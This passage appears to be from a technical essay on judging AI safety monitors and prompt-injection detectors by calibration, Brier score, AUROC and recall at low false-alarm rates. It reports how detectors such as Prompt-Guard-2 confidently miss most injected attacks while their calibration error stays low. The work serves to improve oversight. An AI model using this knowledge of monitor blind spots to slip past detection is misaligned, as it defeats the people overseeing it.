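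The rule treats each conversation separately, so it doesn't fit a team with a fixed workload. If reviewers can read exactly 100 conversations a day, they should read the 100 with the highest scores, however they weigh missed problems against unnecessary reviews, so only the order of the scores matters.

### When a monitor changes the decision

A calibrated monitor can change what an operator does only if the operator's threshold for acting lies between the monitor's lowest and highest scores. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so if they are all below the threshold, the base rate is too, and an operator who knew only the base rate would also leave every exchange alone. If the scores are all above the threshold, the operator would act on every exchange either way.

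Monitor A gives every exchange a score of 1%, so it never changes a decision. Monitor B gives scores of 0.56% and 5%, so it helps only if a miss is between 19 and 179 times as bad as a false alarm. Monitor C gives scores of 0.2% and 80%, so it helps if a miss is between 0.25 and 494 times as bad as a false alarm.

The table shows the total loss from following the rule over the same 10,000 exchanges, 100 of which are harmful, counting each false alarm as one unit.

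| Cost of a miss | Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 5,000 | 3,450 | 1,020 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 4,020 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

In the first row, neither A nor B has a score above 9.1%, so their operators never act. They miss all 100 harmful exchanges and lose 1,000 units, the same as with no monitor. C's operator acts on the upper band and loses 20 units to 20 false alarms and 200 to 20 misses. If B's operator flagged its upper band anyway, they would lose 950 units to false alarms and 500 to misses, a total of 1,450, which is worse than ignoring B. In the last row, even C doesn't help, because a miss is weighted so heavily that the operator should act on exchanges with a 0.2% chance of harm.

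C's operator could have calculated the 220 units before knowing how any exchange turned out, because the scores imply that 20% of the 100 flagged exchanges are harmless and that 0.2% of the 9,900 others are harmful. Höltgen proves that calibrated predictions allow such forecasts of the total cost, provided they are calibrated separately for events with different stakes. If a monitor scores petty fraud too high and requests for poisons too low, the errors can cancel out and leave it calibrated overall, but an operator who follows the rule will then let too many requests for poisons through. Separate scores and thresholds for each kind of harm would avoid this.

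An operator who takes badly calibrated scores at face value can do worse than with no monitor. The earlier monitor, which gives every harmful exchange 40% and every harmless one 20%, separates the cases perfectly. But with a threshold of 9.1%, its operator would act on all 10,000 exchanges and lose 9,900 units, almost ten times the loss with no monitor. After recalibration, the loss would be zero.

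Smaller calibration errors can be harmless. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes a place where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster who announces 0% or 100% on 99 days out of 100 and is always right on those days. On the remaining days, the forecaster says 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. This forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but for any decision, people do at least as well following these forecasts as following a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

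### Rare harm raises the bar

Bayes' rule shows how much separation a given score requires. The likelihood ratio of a score is the share of harmful exchanges that get it divided by the share of harmless exchanges that get it. With $\pi$ for the base rate,

$$\underbrace{\frac{s}{1-s}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

B's upper band contains 50% of the harmful exchanges and 9.6% of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 5.2. C's upper band contains 80% of the harmful exchanges and 0.2% of the harmless ones, so its ratio is 396. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 396 gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that an exchange in C's upper band is harmful.

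The cost rule requires posterior odds above $F/M$. A score therefore justifies action only if

$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{F}{M} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 1% of exchanges are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a score's likelihood ratio has to be above 9.9 to justify acting on it. C is well above that threshold and B is below it. If only 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the ratio has to be above 10,000, and both are below that.

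The next table shows the likelihood ratio needed to reach each score. The last column gives the highest false positive rate a monitor could have at the lower base rate if it caught every harmful exchange. A monitor that caught only half of them would need half that rate.

| Score | Likelihood ratio at a base rate of 1% | Likelihood ratio at 1 in 100,000 | Highest false positive rate at 1 in 100,000 |
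|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1,010 | 1 in 1,010 |
| 10% | 11 | 11,111 | 1 in 11,111 |
| 50% | 99 | 99,999 | 1 in 99,999 |

C's flags are much less reliable when harm is this rare. Suppose it scores 10 million exchanges, again with 100 harmful ones, and keeps its recall of 80% and its false positive rate of 0.2%. It flags 80 harmful exchanges and about 20,200 harmless ones, so its precision falls from 80% to 0.4%. Its AUROC is still 0.90, because it separates harmful from harmless exchanges as well as before.

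Operators also have to decide what counts as one case. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, so a monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm in a single task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per check will raise an alarm in 40% of harmless tasks if it checks each task ten times and the errors are independent. To keep false alarms to 1 in 100,000 tasks with 100 checks per task, a monitor would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10 million per check. The requirement is less strict if the false alarms cluster in the same few tasks.

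### Why cheap actions need less

An operator can have several thresholds for the same score, because each action has its own cost. Suppose that letting a harmful exchange through costs 1,000 units and that each action below would prevent the harm. The costs are invented, and the base rate is again 1%.

| Action | Cost if the exchange is harmless | Threshold | Scores above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second automatic check | 1 | 0.1% | All scores from A, B and C |
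| Reading by a person | 20 | 2.0% | Upper bands of B and C |
| Refusal | 100 | 9.1% | Upper band of C |
| Account ban | 5,000 | 83% | None |

B's score of 5% is enough to justify having a person read the conversation, but not a refusal. C's 80% justifies a refusal but not a ban. The second check takes so few resources that the operator could run it on every conversation, without a monitor to select them. Logging has a smaller benefit because it prevents no harm by itself, but a low score can still justify it because storing a conversation costs very little.

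At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, even a second automatic check requires a likelihood ratio of 100, which C's upper band has and B's doesn't. Human review requires a ratio of 2,000, which neither has. This is a good reason to put a second automatic check between a weak monitor and a human reviewer.

A weak score can justify refusals only if misses do so much harm that the operator accepts refusing many harmless requests. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An account ban is harder to justify this way because it can cut a harmless user off from everything else they were doing with the model, so $F$ is large as well.

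### Proper losses average over all thresholds

The monitor with the best Brier score may not be the best one for a particular threshold. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, review a result that they credit to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) and Schervish (1989): every proper loss, such as the Brier score, is a weighted average of the decision losses that operators with different thresholds would incur.

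To see this for the Brier score, scale the costs so that $F + M = 1$. An operator with threshold $t$ then pays $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a miss. If a harmless exchange gets the score $s$, every operator whose threshold is below $s$ raises a false alarm. If a harmful exchange gets $s$, every operator whose threshold is above $s$ misses it. Adding up these costs over all thresholds, and doubling them, gives

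$$2\int_0^s t\,dt = s^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\int_s^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-s)^2$$

which are the two Brier penalties. The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 the same weight. Log loss weights each threshold by $\frac{1}{t(1-t)}$, so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

B changes decisions only at thresholds between 0.56% and 5%. This is less than a twentieth of the range the Brier score covers, which is why B looks better under log loss.

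Two monitors with the same Brier score can therefore suit different operators. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people learning to judge probabilities from an AI model's output, gives the example of two calibrated systems that look for cancer cells in images, half of which contain them. One system gives 0% to a sixth of the images, 50% to two thirds and 100% to the last sixth. The other gives 21% to half of the images and 79% to the rest. Their Brier scores are identical. With the same scaling of costs, and compared with never intervening, the first system saves 0.292 per image at a threshold of 25% and the second saves 0.269. At a threshold of 50%, the first saves 0.083 and the second saves 0.144.

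Similar reversals can occur when harm is rare. Suppose monitor D scores two of the 100 harmful exchanges at 100% and every other exchange at 0.98%. B and D then have the same Brier score to four decimal places, 0.0097. If a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, an operator using D has losses equivalent to 980 false alarms, compared with 1,000 using B. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the losses are 4,900 with D and 3,450 with B.

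Medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score for including thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues accept the point and propose averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. An operator who can't say whether a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms or 200 could average from 0.5% to 5%. This seems better than either the full Brier score or a single guess. It is also better than accuracy, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. Yet when Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference.

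AUROC has a similar problem. For calibrated scores it too is an average over thresholds, but the weights depend on the model's own scores, not on how much harm each kind of mistake does the operator. Gao tested a monitor that reads an agent's activations just after the agent has received a planted malicious instruction, and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. Its AUROC was 0.92. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction in at least one of ten attempts. The sample is small, and Gao had decided in advance that a firm result needed 40 such cases. Other monitors did better at the same false-alarm target. One for high-stakes inputs, with an AUROC of 0.96, detected 64% of those inputs, and one that predicted whether a model would refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.94, detected 72% of the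 refusals. An operator needs to know these detection rates, and they can't be worked out from the AUROCs.

### When one monitor is better for everyone

Sometimes the choice of threshold doesn't matter, because one monitor is at least as good as another at all of them. This is the same as the refinement ordering, in which adding random noise to the better forecaster's predictions can reproduce the worse one's. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, collect several equivalent conditions for it. One of them amounts to comparing savings. With costs scaled as before, acting on a calibrated score $s$ saves $s - t$ on average compared with leaving the exchange alone, and an operator acts only when that is positive. Monitor X is at least as refined as monitor Y exactly when

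$$\mathbb{E}\,[\max(s_X - t,\,0)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,[\max(s_Y - t,\,0)] \quad \text{for every } t$$

Each side is a line that bends only at the monitor's own scores, so to check this for C and B we only need to compare their savings at their four scores. C's savings are at least as large as B's at each one. Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one curve is never above the other, that forecaster is at least as good for every user. The curves for B and D cross, so neither monitor is better for everyone.

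DeGroot and Fienberg also use a broader ordering, sufficiency, which applies to uncalibrated forecasters too and is the same as refinement for calibrated ones. One monitor is sufficient for another if adding random noise to its scores can reproduce the distribution of the other's scores, with the same noise working for both harmful and harmless exchanges. This condition doesn't depend on the base rate, so C remains more informative when harm becomes rarer, as long as both monitors score each kind of exchange as before and the operator recalibrates them.

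Many pairs of monitors have no such ranking, which is a problem for a company that sells one guard model to customers with different costs. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the largest advantage one predictor has over another in any decision problem, with payoffs on a common scale. For calibrated predictors, this means finding the threshold at which their savings differ most. The seller can use this measure to find the worst case across customers, but a customer who knows their own threshold should compare the monitors at that threshold.

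An operator with two unranked monitors might want to combine them. DeGroot and Fienberg show that picking one of the two scores at random keeps calibration but can't improve on both monitors. Averaging the scores can destroy calibration. If a perfect monitor gives a harmful exchange 100% and A gives it 1%, the average is 50.5%, although every exchange with that average is harmful. The best combination depends on how often harm occurs for each pair of scores, and *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that the calibration of the separate forecasts doesn't determine how often that is.

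### Is a low score an honest answer?

A defender of monitor A could object that 1% may be the right score for every exchange. If nothing in the text distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, any other score would be made up, and developers who demand bolder scores will get monitors that are confidently wrong. Masnadi-Shirazi gives a supporting example in which two forecasters see the same air-pressure reading, which means a 70% chance of rain. The forecaster who announces 100% looks more refined than the one who announces 70%, but is only miscalibrated.

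This is a good reason not to push A's scores towards 0 and 1, but it doesn't help an operator who has to choose which exchanges to stop. A score that accurately reflects uncertainty is still useful, because the operator can see that it isn't a sound basis for refusing requests and that it may be worth spending money on better evidence or on safeguards that apply to every user.

In a related dispute, Perdomo and Recht argue that calibration is useful for communication but little else. Höltgen replies that a calibrated predictor leads to better decisions than a miscalibrated one that distinguishes cases equally well. The monitor that gives 40% and 20% supports Höltgen's point, since recalibrating it cuts its operator's loss from 9,900 units to zero, although recalibrating A would not reduce the loss at all.

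If the text is uninformative, A needs new evidence, such as the earlier conversation or the account's history. How strong that evidence must be depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm and on how common harmful exchanges are. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and 1% of exchanges are harmful, a clue justifies action on its own only if it is at least 9.9 times as common in harmful exchanges as in harmless ones. For example, a clue found in half of the harmful exchanges would have to appear in no more than about 5% of the harmless ones.

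## Why can a monitor with a low calibration error miss most attacks?

To use the cost rule, an operator needs to know how a monitor scores harmful exchanges and how it scores harmless ones. A calibration error doesn't contain that information. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had language models decide whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. Roughly half of the items were harmful. Three of the results show that a model's ECE is only loosely related to the share of harm it catches.

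| Model | ECE | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 9% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 54% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 8% | 85% |

OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models in Hu's main ranking, which excludes Qwen2.5-32B because Hu ran it at mixed numerical precision. Hu used the confidence version of the ECE, which compares a model's confidence in its verdicts with how often they are right. OLMo was right on 68% of the items, and with an ECE of 0.127 its average confidence can't have been above 81%. It was therefore less overconfident than the others, but it still missed most of the harm. The ECE formula treats a miss and an equally confident false alarm alike.

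### Constant scores get a low measured error

Monitor A, which gives every exchange a score of 1%, has a true ECE of zero, as do the more useful monitors B and C. But a developer can only measure the ECE on a limited sample, where chance differences between scores and outcomes make it positive even for a calibrated monitor. These differences tend to be smaller for monitors with uninformative scores.

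*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an extreme example. Each case has its own true probability between 1/3 and 2/3, with all values equally likely. One forecaster knows these probabilities and reports them. Another knows nothing about the individual cases and always says 50%. If we group the cases by their exact forecast, each of the first forecaster's groups contains a single case. Its outcome is 0 or 1, so the gap between forecast and outcome is at least 1/3. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore also at least 1/3, however large the sample. The second forecaster has one group, in which about half of the outcomes are 1. With 10,000 cases, the ECE would be about 0.004. Even a forecaster who always said 51%, which is wrong, would have an ECE of only about 0.01.

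In practice, people measure the ECE over bins of many cases rather than groups of one, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with $n$ cases spread over $m$ bins, the chance error is of the order of $\sqrt{m/n}$ for the truthful forecaster and $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the constant one. With ten bins, the truthful forecaster's error is about three times as large as the constant forecaster's. Chance error is also why the binned ECE tends to overestimate the true calibration error, a bias that *V-ECE* (2026) lists among the ECE's faults.

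The same thing can happen with monitors. On a random sample of 1,000 exchanges, A's measured ECE would average about 0.0025, and B's would average about 0.0035 if its two scores fall in separate bins. C is also informative, but its measured ECE would average about 0.0020, lower than A's, because few of its outcomes are in doubt. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all of any monitor's scores on any labelled sample with their average never raises the measured ECE, because scores that were too high and scores that were too low then cancel out. The result also covers the other calibration measures in use before they introduced their own.

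A developer who picks the monitor version with the lowest measured ECE may therefore get one that separates cases less well. Lu and colleagues similarly found that image classifiers that predicted better tended to have lower calibration errors with one number of bins but higher errors with another.

### A measure without this flaw

Hartline and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster gets the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. Their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), has this property. It splits the scores at a boundary $q$, adds up the differences between score and outcome on each side, and squares the two sums. It then averages the result over all boundaries between 0 and 1:

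$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{s_i<q}(s_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{s_i\ge q}(s_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

Here $T$ is the number of cases. When the scores are the true probabilities, each bin's sum differs from zero only by chance, and the expected square of that sum is the summed variance of the outcomes in the bin. Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the expected total is the same however the cases are divided into bins. Putting all the cases into one bin therefore gives no advantage, whereas it tends to lower the ordinary binned ECE because a large bin has less chance error per case than a small one.

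For a calibrated monitor, the expected ATB is the Brier score divided by $T$, so ATB ranks C ahead of B and B ahead of A. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that a truthful measure never gives a calibrated monitor a higher expected error than a less refined one.

But the reward for being informative shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 exchanges, the expected ATB is 0.99 millionths for A and 0.36 millionths for C. If all of C's scores were a tenth of a percentage point too high, its expected ATB would rise to about 1.3 millionths, and C would rank below A. Someone using ATB to tune a monitor has no incentive to flatten its scores, but an operator choosing between monitors should still compare refinement errors, or recall and false positive rates.

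### Harmless cases dilute the error

Almost all real traffic is harmless, which also keeps the ECE low. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves how much this matters for detectors of prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text, such as an email or web page, to divert the model that reads it from its task.

Suppose a detector gives scores close to zero to $m$ attacks in a test of $N$ cases. Biswas proves that these misses add at most $m/N$ to the ECE. The bound follows from the weights in the formula. If a bin holds $n_b$ cases, turning $k_b$ of them from harmless to harmful raises its observed harm rate by $k_b/n_b$. The bin has weight $n_b/N$, so the ECE rises by at most $k_b/N$. The $k_b$ add up to $m$ over all the bins, so the total increase is at most $m/N$.

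A detector that gives every case a 0% probability of being an attack will miss all 100 attacks in a dataset, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.01 if the dataset has 10,000 cases and 0.0001 if it has a million.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proves that recalibration can't reduce an operator's average loss by more than the ECE, when the costs of a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to one. But when harm is rare, the average loss on this scale is small to begin with, so even a low ECE can leave room for recalibration to prevent most of it. Suppose 1% of exchanges are harmful, and a monitor gives those a 0.5% probability of harm and everything else 0%. Its ECE is just under 0.01, yet an operator with a threshold of 9.1% would miss every harmful exchange. After recalibration, the operator would catch them all. A low ECE also doesn't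 limit how much a monitor that better separates harmful exchanges from harmless ones could reduce that loss.

### What happened with Prompt-Guard-2

Biswas tested the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt-Guard-2, Meta's prompt-injection detector. One test combined 778 harmless documents with 60 attacks that inserted scams or misinformation at the end of emails and tables. Biswas reports the ordinary ECE over all the documents, which he calls pooled, and the ECE over the attacks alone. The last two columns of the table show the errors that two monitors with constant scores would have on the same mix. These values follow from the definitions and are not in his paper.

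| | 86M detector | 22M detector | Always 0% | Always 7.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Attack-only error | 0.907 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.93 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At a threshold Biswas had set on simpler prompts, the smaller detector missed 54 of the 60 attacks (90%). The larger one missed 13 (22%) but flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents, compared with 2.7% for the smaller one. The pooled calibration errors barely reflect these differences.

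Biswas writes that an ECE of 0.062 would pass a standard calibration audit, but it shouldn't pass a careful one. Attacks make up 60 of the 838 documents, or 7.2%, so a monitor that scores every document zero has an ECE of 0.072. That is also the worst ECE possible on this mix for a monitor whose scores are all too low, and both detectors are close to it. An auditor would have noticed this by comparing the ECE with the share of attacks.

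Another of Biswas's tests used 150 attacks of a different kind with the same 778 harmless documents. Both detectors had a pooled error of 0.159, while a detector that always answered zero would have an error of 0.162. The smaller detector's pooled error more than doubled between the two tests, mostly because this one had more attacks. Its error on attacks alone rose only from 0.982 to 0.995.

### What the attack-only error measures

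Every attack has the outcome 1, so the attack-only calibration error is one minus the average score of the attacks. The monitor in the last column gives every document 7.2%, which is perfectly calibrated on this mix, but its attack-only error is 0.93, worse than the larger detector's. Biswas reads the attack-only figures as severe miscalibration that the pooled ECE hides, but they are better evidence that the monitors give attacks low scores.

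There is a simple formula for calibrated monitors. Let $\pi$ be the base rate and $R$ the share of the Brier uncertainty that the monitor removes. $R$ equals the average score of the harmful cases minus that of the harmless ones, and all the scores together average $\pi$. It follows that

$$\text{attack-only error} = (1-\pi)(1-R)$$

This gives 0.99 for monitor A, 0.97 for B and 0.36 for C, although all three are perfectly calibrated. So for calibrated monitors, the attack-only error measures lack of resolution.

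For other monitors, the attack-only calibration error can mislead in the opposite direction, because a monitor that gives every input a 100% probability of being an attack has an error of zero. In Hu's results, Llama-3.1-8B came close to this, with a calibration error of only 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones, most of which it flagged. Biswas avoids this problem by also reporting the false positive rate.

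The smaller Prompt-Guard-2 detector was miscalibrated on the test mix too. Of the documents it let through, 6.7% contained attacks, although it had scored every one below 2.1%. But its calibration depends on how common attacks are. If only one document in 1,000 contained an attack and the detector behaved as before, about 0.09% of the documents it let through would contain one. Scores below 2.1% might then be about right, or even too high, and the detector would still miss 90% of the attacks.

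Recalibration wouldn't fix the larger detector either. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag only 1% of these harmless documents, the detector missed 68% of the attacks.

The test used only sixty attacks, all from one dataset. Biswas gives 95% intervals of 82% to 97% for the smaller detector's miss rate and 12% to 33% for the larger one's. The smaller detector missed most of these attacks, but the rates could be quite different for other scams or documents. The misses seem to matter in practice. Biswas ran about 210 injections of several kinds against two open models, and about four in ten worked. Those the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught.

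### Confident misses

Biswas also proposes a measure called severity, the average of one minus the detector's score across the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to estimate it. Biswas concludes that when these detectors miss an attack, they rate it as almost certainly not an attack.

Most of this result comes from the thresholds. An attack counts as missed only if its score is below the threshold $t$, so severity is always above $1-t$. The larger detector's threshold was 0.004, so its severity had to be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and confirms that the missed attacks didn't score just below the threshold. Their average scores were between 0.001 and 0.007, or 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold, depending on the test.

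That check shows that a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have caught many of the missed exchanges, but it doesn't make severity a good way to compare monitors. With thresholds at their upper scores, B's missed exchanges all score 0.56% and C's all score 0.2%, so their severities are 0.994 and 0.998. C does worse on severity although it is the better monitor for every operator. When harm is rare, a good monitor should give very low scores to the exchanges it lets through, and the few harmful ones among them get the same low scores.

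Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, take a different approach to confident mistakes. Their calibrated size ratio compares each mistake with the confidence behind it:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{mistakes}}\frac{1}{1-\text{confidence}}$$

A monitor that is 99% confident should be wrong once in 100 cases, and each mistake at that confidence adds 100 to the sum, so a calibrated monitor has a ratio of about 1. An overconfident monitor has a higher ratio. The ratio can provably be as large as you like while the ECE stays below $1/N$, because one mistake made with near-total confidence is enough. For the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 detector, Biswas's figures imply a ratio of at least 14 from the 54 missed attacks alone. A calibrated detector would need a test set at least 14 times as large to make that many mistakes at that confidence.

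This ratio detects overconfidence better than the ECE does, but monitor A still passes with a ratio of exactly 1, because it is 99% confident that each exchange is safe and is wrong 1% of the time. The paper's remedy is to also report confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of total confidence that falls on correct verdicts. This works poorly when harm is rare, because "safe" is nearly always the correct verdict. If a score above 50% counts as "harmful", A gets 0.9900, B gets 0.9902 and C gets 0.9964.

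### What to report instead

Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate separates the three monitors much more clearly. Suppose an operator can tolerate flagging 1% of harmless exchanges and reaches exactly that rate by flagging a random part of a band where necessary. A then catches 1% of the harmful exchanges, B about 5% and C about 80%, so the likelihood ratios of their flags are about 1, 5 and 80. Operators can combine these ratios with their own base rate, even if the developer tested on a different mix of harmful and harmless exchanges.

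Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless cases. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless cases is $(1-f)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $f$, a developer needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) uses the same formula to calculate how many allowed inputs are needed to bound the harm rate among them.

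| False positive rate to rule out | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Showing that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless cases if it raises no false alarms, and about 47,000 if it raises one. Biswas used 778 harmless documents, so even a result with no false alarms could rule out only rates above 1 in 260. He set the thresholds for a 1% false alarm rate on 399 harmless prompts, so each threshold depended on roughly the four highest scores.

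A developer can collect 30,000 harmless exchanges by running the monitor on ordinary traffic, which is almost entirely harmless, and having people read only the flagged exchanges. The exchanges should come from many different users, because 100 similar requests from one person are weaker evidence than 100 requests from different people. Attacks are harder to collect, and they are needed to measure recall. If a monitor catches half of 60 attacks, the 95% interval for its recall extends about 13 percentage points either way. If it catches half of 1,000 attacks, the interval extends about 3 points either way.

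Recall at one false positive rate describes the monitor at only one threshold. Resolution covers the whole range of scores, so it is also worth reporting, as the share of uncertainty the monitor removes, alongside the base rate. Readers can also use the base rate to judge the ECE, as with Prompt-Guard-2.

### Is sharpness neglected?

Some AI safety papers concentrate on calibration at the expense of separation, the mistake for which Yates criticised psychologists. *ProbGuard* (2026), for example, presents a monitor that estimates risk from the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, before the answer is complete. The paper reports the Brier score next to the ECE but treats both as measures of calibration, although a lower Brier score can also come from better separation.

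Most of the field, though, has focused on how well monitors separate harmful cases from harmless ones, rather than on calibration. Hu notes that moderation benchmarks usually report accuracy or F1, which combines precision and recall, and leave out calibration. According to Biswas, benchmarks for prompt-injection detectors typically report F1 and AUROC. All of these metrics depend on that separation, even if the benchmarks don't call it sharpness or resolution. Recall at a fixed false positive rate also depends on it, and is closer to what an operator needs. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard, reports classification performance, calibration, and the number of wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

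Reporting both kinds of measure is sensible because a monitor often does well on one and badly on the other. Messoudi and Mansar tested the guard model Qwen3Guard on a set of prompts, half of them injections. Its ECE was 0.474, close to the worst that a monitor with scores near zero could get, but its AUROC was 0.968. It missed more than 90% of the attacks with a threshold of 15%, but only about 16% with a threshold chosen from labelled examples, which still let 94% of the harmless prompts through. Another model, which judged whether documents were relevant to a question, had a much better ECE of 0.051, but its AUROC was only 0.60, so no threshold could separate the relevant documents from the irrelevant ones well.

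Researchers often measure separation on test sets where harm is common, which makes false alarms seem unimportant. C's F1, for example, is 0.80 at a base rate of 1% but below 0.01 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. This criticism is easier to defend than the complaint that researchers neglect sharpness, which is too broad.

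## Does better calibration cost sharpness?

A developer can usually fix a monitor's badly calibrated scores without making it worse at separating cases, because adjusting the scores of a finished monitor needn't change the order in which it ranks exchanges. But some adjustments discard useful distinctions, and some training methods meant to improve calibration have made networks much worse at ranking their own answers.

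### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters should aim at "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". They were writing about quantities such as wind speed, for which a forecast is a probability distribution over possible values. A sharp forecast is a narrow distribution.

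They supported the proposal with a simulation. Each day, the simulation draws a number from a bell curve centred on zero, then draws the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. The ideal forecaster knows the first number and gives the second curve as its forecast. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the number and gives the same wide curve every day, much as monitor A gives every exchange the base rate. A standard calibration check divides each forecast curve into slices of equal probability and counts how often the outcome lands in each slice. Over 10,000 days both forecasters passed, as did two others with deliberate flaws. However, the forecasts differed in width. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals averaged 3.29 units, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

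Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, object that this example is unrealistic for forecasts of a time series. Inflation this quarter depends on inflation last quarter, so a forecaster who ignored recent history would make runs of similar errors, which a test could detect. In the simulation each day is independent of the last, so there are no runs to find. The objection is reasonable for economics but doesn't help much with safety monitors. Exchanges with unrelated users are close to independent, so testing for runs of errors wouldn't expose monitor A.

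Gneiting and colleagues also conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the ideal one. Whether this is true depends on what "calibrated" means. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2011) describes a case in which each day's outcome is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A forecaster picks a small slice of that range at random each day and predicts that the outcome will fall inside it. These forecasts match the true distribution on average and are much sharper than the ideal forecast, but they are worthless. Similarly, if 1% of exchanges are harmful, a monitor could score a random 1% of exchanges at 100% and the rest at 0%. Its average score would equal the base rate, but it wouldn't be calibrated in the usual sense, because only 1% of the exchanges it scored at 100% would be harmful.

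*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) shows that, with the usual definition, the conjecture is true for any proper loss. For the Brier score, this follows from the three-part split, in which a calibrated monitor's loss is the uncertainty minus the spread of its scores. The sharper of two calibrated monitors therefore always has the lower loss.

Tsyplakov nevertheless agrees with Mitchell and Wallis that a separate sharpness criterion is somewhat excessive. A proper loss already combines calibration and sharpness, and perfect calibration may be unattainable, which would leave no forecasters to compare. Applying the principle strictly would also mean rejecting a rain forecaster who is exactly right on 99 days out of 100 and off by two percentage points on the other, in favour of one who always announces 50%. The principle therefore describes the ideal monitor well but is a poor rule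 for choosing between real ones.

### Recalibration that keeps the order

Platt scaling, a common recalibration method, is temperature scaling with a constant added to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = a\,\log\frac{s}{1-s} + b$$

If $a$ is positive, the new scores rank exchanges in the same order as the old ones, so every old threshold has a matching new threshold that flags the same exchanges. The AUROC and the recall at any given false positive rate therefore stay the same.

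The operator does have to move the threshold after recalibration to keep flagging the same exchanges, though. Suppose a monitor gives most harmless exchanges a score of 0.1%, and the operator flags anything at 2% or above. Temperature scaling with a factor of 0.5 turns 0.1% into 3.1%, so if the threshold stays at 2%, the monitor flags nearly everything. The operator would have to raise the threshold to 12.5% to flag the same exchanges. An operator who chose 2% by weighing the harm of misses against the harm of false alarms should keep it if the new scores are calibrated, and accept that the old decisions were wrong. Either way, a change in recall at an unchanged threshold isn't evidence that recalibration made the monitor better at separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

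The guarantee covers a single score for harm. Berta and colleagues note that temperature scaling can change the AUROC when there are more than two classes. Halving all the logits of a guard model with the labels "unsafe", "controversial" and "safe" is one example.

| | Logits: unsafe, controversial, safe | Chance of "unsafe" before | Chance of "unsafe" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange X | 2, −10, 2 | 50% | 50% |
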